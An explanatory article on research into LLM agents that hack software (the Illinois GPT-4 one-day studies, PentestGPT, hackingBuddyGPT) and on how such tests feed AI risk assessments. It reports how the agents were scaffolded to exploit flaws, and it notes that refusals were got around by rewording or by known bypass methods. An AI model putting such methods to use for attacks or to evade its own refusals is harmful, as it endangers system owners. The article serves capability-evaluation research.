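# Academic studies of language models that exploit software flaws, and their use in AI risk assessments

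## What the studies test and how influence can be traced

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. From 2023, university researchers tested whether these models could break into computers. They connected models to ordinary hacking tools, had them attack practice puzzles, copies of real software with published flaws, and small test networks, and counted how often the models got in. Over the same years, the companies that build the models and some governments began testing new models' hacking ability as part of judging how dangerous they were. Their tests and the university studies used similar, sometimes identical, tasks. Working out whether the university studies influenced the company and government tests requires some vocabulary from computer security, a little probability, and a rule for what counts as influence.

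### Flaws and patches

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner did not intend, such as showing a stranger another customer's records. Exploiting a flaw means using it in this way, and the code that does so is called an exploit. A person who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, in private, so that the maker can write a patch, a correction to the faulty code. Many flaws then go into a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), each with a number and a short description.

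Many computer owners do not install a patch right away, which leaves their machines exposed to a flaw that anyone can read about. A flaw that is public but still unpatched on the target system is called a one-day vulnerability. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, a University of Illinois study, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) point out that many disclosures give no step-by-step instructions, so an attacker still has to work out the attack.

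A zero-day vulnerability is ordinarily a flaw that neither the public nor the software's maker knows about. The maker has had zero days to fix it, and an attacker has to discover it before exploiting it. The Illinois group uses the term more loosely, for published flaws that it did not tell the model about. Using these flaws also tests discovery, but because they are published, a model may have read their descriptions during training.

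### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses the next action.

Suppose a user asks an agent which photograph in a folder takes up the most space. The model first requests a list of the folder's contents. The list has forty names but no sizes, so the model requests it again with sizes. The largest file is a video, so the model requests a list of only the photographs, sorted by size, and answers with the first one. Nobody gave it those steps in advance. A hacking agent works the same way, with different tools and a different goal.

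The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around the model. It can be very simple. Fang and colleagues wrote theirs in 91 lines, and it gave the model a web browser, a terminal, web search, file editing and a way to run code. The scaffold can also affect results as much as the model does. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the model Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks in two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a low score may only mean that the researchers built a poor scaffold.

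### Three kinds of target

Security specialists often divide an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the means of attack), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and carrying out the attacker's goal. The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses these stages to compare hacking tests. It finds that exploitation gets much of the attention, while reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside) get little. The targets in the university studies differ mainly in how many of the stages they cover. *PACEbench* (2025) sorts the practical tests into puzzle tasks, single known flaws and simulations of a whole attack.

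The puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which people also play competitively. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or server, and a player solves the task by submitting that string. A computer can mark the answer by comparing two strings, so testers can run hundreds of these tasks. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) listed what the tasks leave out. Nearly all run on Linux servers, the machines are all visible to one another, false leads are rare, and few tasks include monitoring for intruders. Players also post solutions online, so the solutions may be in a model's training data.

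A correct flag is thus weaker evidence than it looks. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 1,435 attempts by six recent models on 240 tasks for the step at which the agent attacked the target. They found such a step behind only 62–87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Not all the remaining flags came from cheating. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's own reasoning, and judged that the model had worked out 115 of them and remembered only nine from training. Milner and colleagues also cite a comparison in which agents solved 14.4% of a much-reused set of tasks but 6.3% of tasks from live contests. A solved CTF usually shows that the agent used one hacking skill in isolation.

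Tests on a single real flaw are closer to real attacks. Researchers install a vulnerable version of real software on an isolated machine and have the agent exploit it, with or without the CVE description. An agent that succeeds can produce a working attack on software that people use outside the laboratory. How far this generalises depends on the choice of flaws. Fang and colleagues used only open-source software because they could not reproduce flaws in closed-source products, and they also had to drop many open-source flaws that they could not reproduce. The researchers also do much of the attacker's job themselves by picking a target they know to be vulnerable, putting it within the agent's reach and leaving it unguarded. A real attacker has to find an organisation that still runs the old version, reach it without being detected, and then use the access.

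Whole-network tests use a cyber range, a closed network of machines for practising or testing attacks, in which the agent has to use what it finds on one machine to get into the next. One of AISI's ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May, a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed AISI's other range, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

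AISI concluded from the April result only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for triggering an alert. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments that added defenders. Their effect depended on the scenario and on how well they acted, so a defender's presence alone did little to determine the outcome. The attacking agents were less stealthy than their prompts asked, so the experiments probably overstate how well defenders detect attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

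Failure on a range is also ambiguous, because the model might have succeeded with a larger budget. AISI capped its April runs at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and expected scores to keep rising with more.

### One attempt or several

Two runs of the same agent on the same task rarely go the same way. Bjarnason and colleagues found that they often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and each later step builds on the earlier ones. A study therefore has to state how many tries the agent had. The usual measures are pass@1, which is the chance of solving a task in a single try, averaged over the tasks, and pass@k, which is the share of tasks solved at least once in k tries. They come from work on programming models, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the standard way to calculate them in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*.

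Suppose every try at every task succeeds with the same probability p, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on 40% of attempts (p = 0.4) and gets five attempts (k = 5), the chance that all five fail is 0.6^5, or about 0.078, so pass@5 is about 92%. A paper could truthfully give either 40% or 92% as the agent's success rate. Fang and colleagues, for example, report both measures for GPT-4, with 40% success per attempt and a pass@5 of 87%.

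Real sets of tasks usually come out below the formula, because some tasks are harder than others. Further tries add nothing on a task that the agent always solves, and almost nothing on one that it hardly ever solves. In the extreme case an agent always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 40%, and its pass@5 is 40% as well. An average of 0.4 is thus compatible with any pass@5 from 40% to 92%. (In mathematical terms, (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal tasks is never below its value at the average p.)

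Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that show the effect on a small scale. Their model solved them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per try.

| Problem | Chance in one try | Chance in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Middling | 17% | 61% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 54% |
| Formula applied to the average | 36% | 89% |

The gap is just as wide in measured data. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues had a pass@1 of 34.4%. The formula gives a pass@5 of about 88%, but the measured figure was 52.9%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on 128 mathematics problems. For each problem, the chance that every try failed shrank exponentially with more tries, but the average across all the problems fell far more slowly because a few were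 nearly impossible.

Researchers therefore can't calculate pass@k from a published average. They have to run each task at least k times; *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer runs. If they run a task n times and c runs succeed, Chen and colleagues' estimate for that task is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n include at least one success.

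The better measure of risk is pass@k if an attacker can retry unnoticed and can tell when an attack has worked, but pass@1 if the first failure alerts a defender. Neither measures whether a model can solve the same task every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that, in a test on business tasks, the model Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries but 18% of them in all 20.

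### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would cause serious harm if someone misused it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from testing whether a model is inclined to do harm. Hacking tests mostly measure ability, since the testers tell the agent to attack. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. A safety framework is a developer's policy that sets the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability.

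### Being cited, being run, changing the tests

Others can use a study of hacking agents by citing it, running its test on their own models, or changing what they test because of it. Showing that each kind of use occurred requires different evidence.

Reference lists show which studies a document cites. The best evidence that testers ran a benchmark is a system card or evaluation report that names it and gives a score, ideally with the number of tasks and the scaffold, since testers may use only part of a benchmark or alter it. A paper can cite a benchmark without running it. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind cite university CTF benchmarks in their survey of existing tests, but for their own measurements they used 50 tasks from an outside supplier, Pattern Labs, because those tasks were not public and models were less likely to have been trained on them.

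The claim that a study changed what others test implies that they would otherwise have tested something else. A single document is unlikely to prove this, so the case has to rest on several kinds of evidence.

Dates can rule out influence. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, listed offensive hacking as a dangerous capability. People at those companies were therefore proposing to test for hacking before the 2024 Illinois paper, though a later study could still have changed how they tested for it. Even when a study precedes a company's test, the dates alone are weak evidence of influence, because a new and more capable model can prompt a university group and a company to run similar tests around the same time.

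Statements by staff are more direct evidence about the decision. Ghanem recalled that AISI commissioned its first CTFs before it began to adapt public ones, because it thought it knew better than contest organisers which risks it wanted to model. The public tasks proved useful because many people had already attempted them, which gave AISI a ready-made human baseline. Ghanem said Cybench, a university benchmark, helped with this because it records how long the first human solution took. On this account, public tasks did not lead AISI to use CTFs, but they gave it a way to judge difficulty. This is one person's recollection of one institute, though evidence of this kind is rarely much more direct.

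Funding can show that interest in a study came before the study itself. Fang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of AI safety research, for partly supporting their work. This suggests that people already worried about AI risk wanted such studies. If so, some of the influence ran from the risk community to the university. The group also reports that it told OpenAI of its findings before publication, and that OpenAI asked it not to release the prompts. OpenAI evidently knew of the work and cared about how it was published, but these exchanges don't show whether it changed any of its tests as a result.

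A citation alone doesn't show that a study influenced the choice of tests in a risk assessment. Authors cite studies to describe the state of a field, support a sentence about risk or criticise a method, often after they have chosen their tests. A study may also have influenced the tests without being cited, because a testing team can pick up an idea from a paper or a conversation and never record its source.

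## Chatbots as assistants to penetration testers

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Companies pay specialists to do this, but there are too few of them. In 2023 a few researchers in computer security and software engineering began trying to relieve the shortage with language models. Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, reviewed the field's first two years and traced it back to their own paper of July 2023, written at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna. A second group released its own system, PentestGPT, in August 2023.

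### A sparring partner for testers

In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, presented at the software engineering conference FSE, Happe and Cito (2023) explore whether a language model could suggest another approach when a penetration tester is stuck. In earlier interviews, testers had told them that they needed colleagues who could do this, or "sparring partners". Happe and Cito also point to a "chronic lack of personnel", citing an industry survey in which the security workforce grew by 11.1% in a year while the shortfall grew by 26.2%.

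Happe and Cito tried planning attacks with AgentGPT and AutoGPT, programs that have a model split a goal into smaller tasks. Given the goal of taking over a company's Windows network, AgentGPT returned a list of attacks that they recognised as realistic and commonly used. With a real company's permission, they then had AutoGPT plan a test of that company from outside. AutoGPT proposed the standard steps and searched the company's website for employees whom an attacker might target with deceptive emails, but it declined to scan the company's network or send the emails. The paper gives no scores for these plans, so the evidence of their quality is the judgement of Happe and Cito, one of whom had worked as a tester for more than ten years.

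In the second experiment, a short program connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine, ran each command the model proposed, and returned the output. The model started with an ordinary user's account and had to gain full control of the machine, a step called privilege escalation that intruders commonly take once they are inside. Happe and Cito report that it "routinely" succeeded, but they give no success rate. Runs differed a good deal, often because the model fixed on one aspect of the machine, and it failed to follow up some of its own findings. The machine had been public since 2018, so GPT-3.5 may have been trained on guides to it.

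GPT-3.5 seldom refused to take part. It refused more often when the program also asked it to describe further weaknesses, but this did not delay the attack, and small changes in wording reduced refusals. No human intervened between commands, so this half of the paper tested a simple agent, although the goal was a helper for people.

### Twelve machines and one professional

The Vienna group then replaced the single machine with twelve and named its agent hackingBuddyGPT. In *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), each machine has exactly one weakness, such as an insecure setting or a password left in a file, so each success shows which kind of weakness the model can exploit. The group built the machines from scratch so that models could not have trained on solutions to them. The agent normally had up to 60 turns per machine. The group first posted the study in October 2023, and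 the results below come from the version accepted for publication two years later.

| Attacker | Machines solved out of 12 | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, small version | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3, large version | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a running summary | 8 | 10 |
| Professional tester | 9 | 11 |
| Two existing automatic tools | 1 and 2 | not tested |

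The agent normally showed the model its earlier commands and their output. In one variant, the model instead kept a running summary, a short list of findings that it rewrote after every command. This doubled GPT-4 Turbo's unaided score, apparently because the model also used the list to note what to try next. It did not improve GPT-3.5 Turbo's score.

Happe and colleagues call GPT-4 Turbo's performance comparable to that of human testers, but they compared it with only one person. This tester had seven years' experience and about five minutes per machine, and solved nine of the twelve machines, one of them by recognising a password from an earlier machine. GPT-4 Turbo's best unaided result across several settings was eight. With so few machines, solving one more or one fewer changes a score by about eight percentage points. The results suggest that GPT-4 Turbo, working alone, could do one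 common stage of an attack about as well as a hurried professional, and much better than the existing tools.

The reported success rates also changed between versions of the study. Henke (2025) writes in *AutoPentest* that GPT-4 typically solved 75–100% of the test cases, a range evidently taken from an earlier version that used partly different models. In the later version, GPT-4 Turbo solved 33–83%.

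The hints stand in for a person who tells the agent where to look. Most name only a type of weakness, but two name the relevant file or folder. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved three times as many machines with hints as without, so the results in the right-hand column reflect the person's contribution as much as the model's.

In the study's cost comparison, GPT-4 Turbo with the running summary cost $1.54 in fees per machine solved, against $5.89 for the tester at an average salary and $17.67 at a typical price for a commercial test. These figures exclude any time a person would spend checking the model's work.

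### PentestGPT and the problem of long tests

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses whole penetration tests, from the first look at a machine to full control of it. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore led the work, and USENIX Security, a leading security conference, published the paper in 2024.

"PentestGPT" first describes a benchmark of 13 practice machines from two training sites, HackTheBox and VulnHub. Seven were easy, four medium and two hard. The known solutions were split into 182 sub-tasks to give credit for partial progress. Plain GPT-4 solved five machines and completed 95 sub-tasks. Google's chatbot Bard solved two machines and completed 50 sub-tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved one and completed 42. The most common cause of failure was losing track of the test, ahead of wrong commands.

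A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The versions of GPT-4 available then had limits of about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a single scanning tool can output thousands. When a conversation exceeds the limit, some of the text has to be dropped, including earlier findings. Even within the limit, the models pursued the latest lead exhaustively and neglected the others. On one practice machine, for example, an attacker has to combine two services that share the same files. GPT-4 found the weakness in the first service but never connected it to the second.

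Deng and colleagues modelled PentestGPT on a human team in which a leader keeps the overall plan and junior testers carry out single tasks without needing to know the rest. The system has three modules, each with its own conversation with the language model. The reasoning module keeps the plan and chooses the next task. The generation module expands that task into detailed steps and then into exact commands, starting a fresh conversation each time so that earlier material does not interfere. The parsing module shortens tool output, web pages and program code before they reach the other modules.

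The plan is a task tree, written in plain text as a nested to-do list. Formally, the tree is a pair (N, A), where N is a set of nodes and A gives each node a set of attributes, such as its status. Each node has exactly one parent, except the root, which has none. An entry for scanning the machine, marked as completed, might list the services found, with tests under each service marked as successful, failed or still to do. The list is much shorter than the conversation that produced it, so the model can read the whole plan at every step.

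A round begins when the user enters a result. The reasoning module updates the tree and then checks that only the lowest entries have changed, because a single action should not alter the rest of the plan. If anything else has changed, the model must redo the update. The module then lists the open tasks and passes the one it rates most likely to lead to a break-in to the generation module. On the machine with the two services, PentestGPT moved between them, found that they held the same files, and guided the tester into the machine.

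PentestGPT running on GPT-4 solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while plain GPT-4 solved four easy machines and one medium one. Every version struggled with the hard machines. Deng and colleagues switched off the modules one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the reasoning module, the system completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than plain GPT-4. Without the parsing module, it did almost as well as the full version. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the reasoning module, which keeps the plan.

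The paper's best-known figures are that PentestGPT completed 228.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 and 58.6% more than GPT-4. Plain GPT-3.5 completed 42 sub-tasks, and 228.6% more than 42 is 138. That same total is 58.6% more than 87, which is near the 95 that plain GPT-4 had completed in the first trial. Both percentages therefore appear to describe PentestGPT running on GPT-4. If so, the larger one combines the effect of the modules with the effect of a better model, and only the smaller one measures the effect of the modules alone. PentestGPT running on GPT-3.5 solved just two machines, both easy. The paper attributes this to GPT-3.5 knowing less about penetration testing, which the modules could not make up for.

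The researchers also tested PentestGPT on ten machines then in use on HackTheBox, with five attempts at each. It succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts (a pass@1 of 34%) and solved five of the ten machines at least once (a pass@5 of 50%). The number of machines solved is given as four in the paper's introduction, but the results for each machine show five. The fees came to $131.50. PentestGPT also solved 9 of the 21 puzzles from an earlier capture-the-flag contest, a score that ranked 24th among 248 teams.

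Some of these solutions may have been in the models' training data. Deng and colleagues say they chose benchmark machines released after 2021 and asked the models whether they knew them, though asking a model what it remembers is a weak check. Henke lists PentestGPT among the systems whose test machines and challenges were public before the training data ended.

### What the human still did

PentestGPT could not act on a target machine directly, so a person ran its commands and copied the results back. When a tool had a graphical interface, the person operated it from their own knowledge and described what it showed.

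Deng and colleagues first tested the plain models with certified penetration testers, and tried to keep the testers' skill out of the results. The testers had to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they saw an obvious mistake, though they could adjust a command that was wrong only for the installed version of a tool. For the later trials of PentestGPT, Deng and colleagues say only that they kept the same experimental environment. Users of the released tool have more freedom, as they can question the plan and rewrite the task tree.

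Later authors doubted that PentestGPT's operator only carried out the model's instructions. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points to a demonstration in which PentestGPT's author carried out some steps independently. It concludes that human intelligence plays some part in the system's success, to a degree that is "not yet clear". The demonstration was separate from the experiment, so it suggests how people used the tool in practice but does not show that the testers broke their rules. Happe and colleagues class PentestGPT as non-autonomous because its operator can correct the model's commands.

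PentestGPT's scores measure advice that a skilled person carried out. They don't show what the model could have done alone, or what an unskilled person could have done with it. They also measure only indirectly how much the tool helps a professional, because the evaluation compared PentestGPT with plain models, rather than comparing testers with and without the tool. The agent hackingBuddyGPT ran its own commands, so its results don't depend on a person's skill in carrying out advice. However, it began with an account on the target machine and attempted only one stage of an attack.

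### Labour, misuse and AI risk

All three papers present the work as a way to help testers or save their labour. Deng and colleagues describe penetration testing as a "labor-intensive process" that cannot keep up with demand. The Illinois group had dismissed exercises like those in the Linux study as "toy problems". In that study, Happe and colleagues reply that professionals spend most of their time on such problems, and they find "the challenge of aiding the vast majority of security professionals worth our time". GitHub, which hosts software code, paid for part of the Linux study, while a foundation concerned with AI safety supported the Illinois group.

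The main danger the papers discuss is that criminals or hostile states could use the same tools. Happe and Cito argue in their closing section that restricting access to models will not work, because attackers can run and adapt models on their own computers. They write that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that defenders need to prepare. The Linux study's ethics section states the same view ("we cannot contain their threat anymore") and gives it as a reason to release the code and logs for defenders to study.

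Deng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse too. They write that they "actively promote ethical guidelines", work with security communities and monitor how people use the tool. They also published the code and used known methods of getting around the models' refusals. Their long-term aim was a system for "a user without in-depth security domain knowledge", which they present as a benefit, though people assessing misuse would worry about such users.

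None of the three papers discusses the possibility that people might lose control of a capable model, or proposes using hacking scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed something similar in May 2023, before any of the three appeared. The two lines of work seem to have begun separately, the first because of a shortage of staff and the second because of concern about the models themselves.

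*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced autonomous hacking agents. In 72% of them, the stated benefit was to relieve a shortage of testers or to "democratize" security. Some 57% mentioned that attackers could use the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. Only two papers noted that better models would make their tool easier to abuse. The audit excluded benchmarks and capability evaluations, which are more likely to discuss AI risk, so its findings represent tool builders better than the field as a whole.

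Members of the Vienna group have since become more pessimistic about the balance between attack and defence. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) judge that the net effect favours attackers in the short term, but think wider access to security testing may help defenders later.

### Replacing the operator

Connecting a model to hacking tools was tedious in 2023. Function calling, which lets a model request an action in a fixed format that a program can carry out, made this easier in 2024, and researchers could then more easily replace the operator with a program. Happe and colleagues found that several of the new agents kept PentestGPT's separation of planning from execution. All the later papers they reviewed, including those from Illinois, cited the first Vienna paper, PentestGPT or both. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe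 and Cito (2025), of the Vienna group, combined PentestGPT's task tree with hackingBuddyGPT's command loop to attack a simulated company network without an operator.

Automating the work improved results only a little, at least with the model and scaffold that Henke tested. Henke compared an agent running on GPT-4o with a person using the same model through the ChatGPT website. On three HackTheBox machines, both completed 15–25% of the sub-tasks, with the agent slightly ahead. The agent cost $96.20 over all the experiments, while a month's ChatGPT subscription cost $20.

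Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) report in *APT-Agent* that their fully automated system succeeded in 84.29% of end-to-end attacks, compared with 18.57% for PentestGPT under matched conditions. PentestGPT was designed around a human operator, so the size of the gap depends partly on what the operator was allowed to do. By then, the companies that the early papers were meant to help could also buy such agents. Amazon's cloud business made an autonomous penetration-testing service commercially available in March 2026, according to Happe, Cito and Wachter.

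## The Illinois studies of GPT-4 and published flaws

In the first half of 2024, a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign group led by Daniel Kang, an assistant professor of computer science, released three papers in which GPT-4 attacked software on its own. In February the group's agent attacked practice websites. In April an agent that was given a description of each flaw exploited 13 of 15 flaws in real software. In June a team of agents attacked real software without the descriptions. The April result, usually given as 87%, spread quickly through the technology press, and security specialists soon disputed what it meant.

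### Why Kang took up the subject

Kang had worked on making machine learning easier for scientists and analysts to use, according to the university's article *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024). He told Adams that when ChatGPT came out, he saw it would be "a big deal for nonexperts", which led him to study where AI and computer security meet. His first projects concerned misuse, including cheap personalised scam emails and ways around a chatbot's safeguards. The Vienna and Singapore groups wanted to help trained testers, while Kang seems to have been more interested in what untrained people could do. Open Philanthropy partly funded both the February and April studies.

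### Practice websites

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could exploit 15 different flaws, which they built into working websites on isolated machines. Some of these flaws are very common. In SQL injection, for example, text that a visitor types into a form reaches the site's database as a command. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants a script that runs in another visitor's browser. The group rated four flaws easy, six medium and five hard, and set a goal for each, such as stealing private user information. The agent had five attempts of ten minutes each. The group told it to hack the site, but not which flaw to look for.

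The scaffold took as few as 85 lines of code. It gave the model a web browser, a terminal, a way to run code and six public documents about web hacking. The model's detailed prompt included instructions to be creative, follow promising strategies to the end and try something else when they failed. The paper's success rates for each flaw add up as follows.

| Difficulty | Flaws exploited at least once | Successful attempts |
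|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 4 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Medium | 5 of 6 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Hard | 2 of 5 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All | 11 of 15 (73%) | 32 of 75 (43%) |

GPT-4 exploited two of the easy flaws on every attempt. Fang and colleagues suggest that these are standard teaching examples and probably appeared many times in its training data. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open-source models exploited none. One of them, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack in a quarter of its attempts but could not use the website's responses to complete it. OpenAI's service did not block any of its models' attacks at the time.

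The group then removed parts of the scaffold. Without the six documents, which anyone could download, or with a less detailed prompt, GPT-4 exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones. With neither the documents nor the detailed prompt, its success rate fell from 73% to 13%, not far above GPT-3.5's. A developer who tested GPT-4 with a plain prompt might have concluded that it was nearly harmless in this respect.

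Fang and colleagues also ran the agent on about 50 real websites. They chose older sites that looked unmaintained and left out those too simple to have such flaws. The paper does not mention asking the owners for permission. The agent found a cross-site scripting flaw on one site. That site stored no personal information, and the researchers could not find contact details for its creator. They write that they found "no concrete harm" from the flaw. Yet in their conclusion they call the study's results "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models", a claim that nothing else in the paper supports.

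Within weeks, Chris Rohlf, a security specialist who had previously tested web applications, published a critique titled *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024). It points out that GPT-4 found only one flaw on 50 sites chosen because they were likely to be weak. It also objects that the study has no baseline. Existing tools such as sqlmap and Burp already find and exploit many of these kinds of flaw by trying large numbers of inputs, but the group did not run them on its websites. The study's results show that GPT-4 could carry out the attacks, but not that it gave an attacker anything new.

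### Real software with published flaws

In the April study, Fang and colleagues used real software instead of practice sites. They took 14 flaws from the CVE catalogue and similar catalogues, and added ACIDRain, a flaw in how online shops handle simultaneous requests. Thieves had used a form of ACIDRain to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the flaws were in web software, such as WordPress plugins and a ticketing system, but one was in a Python package and another was in a program that isolates applications from each other. Eight of the 15 flaws had a severity rating of high or critical in the CVE catalogue.

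GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two existing tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. Fang and colleagues took this as a possible sign of an "emergent capability", meaning one that appears suddenly once models become good enough. However, they could not test GPT-4's closest rivals, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as ITPro noted in *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*. The study compared GPT-4 only with clearly weaker models, most of which could hardly use tools, so it provides little evidence of how suddenly the ability appeared.

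Memorization probably does not explain the result, because eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those. It failed on one in a web application whose menus the agent could not navigate. The other was described in Chinese, which may have caused the failure because the agent's prompt was in English.

The group then withheld the descriptions, and GPT-4 exploited only one flaw in 15. It identified the right flaw in five cases but turned only one of these into a working attack. The agent took almost as many steps as before, 21 on average instead of 24. It usually settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it, without going back to try another type. (The paper also reports that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the flaws published after its training data ended. No whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, but five out of nine does,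 so the group may have counted only the nine it could exploit with a description.)

On the practice websites, by contrast, the agent had exploited 11 of 15 flaws without being told what they were. The February agent had the six documents, which the April paper does not list among its agent's tools, but the targets were also very different. Real applications are large, and in one successful attack on a WordPress site, the agent spent 70 of its 100 steps navigating the site. The 73% from February is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-4 could find flaws in software that people actually use.

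### How much 13 out of 15 can show

Suppose the 15 flaws were a random sample from a large collection, and the agent could exploit a share p of that collection. The sample is compatible with a range of values of p. A common way to calculate the range, Wilson's 95% interval, keeps every p that satisfies

|13/15 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/15)

The square root is the typical distance between p and the share observed in a sample of 15. Solving for p gives a range of about 62% to 96%. The agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after the training data ended, which gives a range of about 52% to 95%. The study's results are consistent with an agent that exploits three flaws in five and with one that exploits nearly all of them.

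The comparison shows that the description mattered. One success in 15 is consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 30%, far below the range for 13 successes.

Even these ranges are too narrow as estimates for published flaws in general, because the sample wasn't random. The group kept only open-source software flaws that it could reproduce, and two of the 15 share a catalogue number. Rohlf (2024) points out in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that the catalogue gains thousands of entries a year, and suspects that choosing easily reproduced flaws made the result misleading. A flaw that researchers can set up quickly is probably also easier than average to exploit, which would push the score up. Some of the same researchers later built a larger benchmark of web flaws, CVE-Bench.

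### The price of an exploit

Fang and colleagues also estimate that the agent is cheaper than a human expert. An average attempt used 347,000 tokens of input at $10 per million and 1,700 tokens of output at $30 per million, or $3.52. Since 40% of attempts succeeded, each success cost $3.52 / 0.40 = $8.80. They assume a security expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour, or $25, which is 2.8 times as much. They present these figures as rough estimates.

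The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that an expert needs half an hour, and nobody timed one. An expert who needed less than about 11 minutes would have been cheaper than the agent. On the other hand, $50 an hour covers only the expert's salary. In the Vienna group's cost comparison, a commercial test cost three times the tester's pay, and at that rate the expert's half hour would cost $75.

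The $8.80 is also the cost per successful attempt, and an attacker who has already broken in gains nothing from doing it again. Five attempts at each of the 15 flaws would cost $264 and exploit 13 of them, or about $20 per exploited flaw, which is not far below the $25 for a person. An attacker who could tell when an attack had worked would stop sooner and pay less. In the study, though, researchers checked by hand whether each attack had worked, and the estimate leaves out their time and the time spent building the agent.

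Most of the saving depends on somebody else having already found and described the flaw. Without the descriptions, the agent took nearly as many steps, so 75 attempts would have cost roughly $230 and exploited one flaw.

The February paper's comparison was more favourable to the agent, at $9.81 per website against about $80 for a person. Fang and colleagues based the human figure on five attempts of 20 minutes each. Counting only one attempt, as they did two months later, would lower the human cost to about $17, which is less than twice the agent's cost instead of about eight times.

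### Whether the agent copied published exploits

Rohlf's main objection to the April study is that the agent may not have worked out the attacks itself. He found simple, public exploit code for 11 of the flaws. The US government's vulnerability database linked to this code, and the agent could search the web. In Rohlf's view, GPT-4 was combining material others had written, which is useful automation but not a new hacking ability.

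Rohlf did not show that the agent used this code, and the group did not release the logs that would settle the question. The fall from 13 flaws to one doesn't settle it either, because an agent without the description doesn't know which flaw to look up and so loses both the explanation of the flaw and any published exploit. Rohlf proposed a test that would have separated the two, a run with the description but without web search. He tried this himself, though only on one flaw and with a chatbot, and GPT-4 failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, a TechSpot article, also fits his account. It reports that GPT-4 needed the full description and further information from the links in it.

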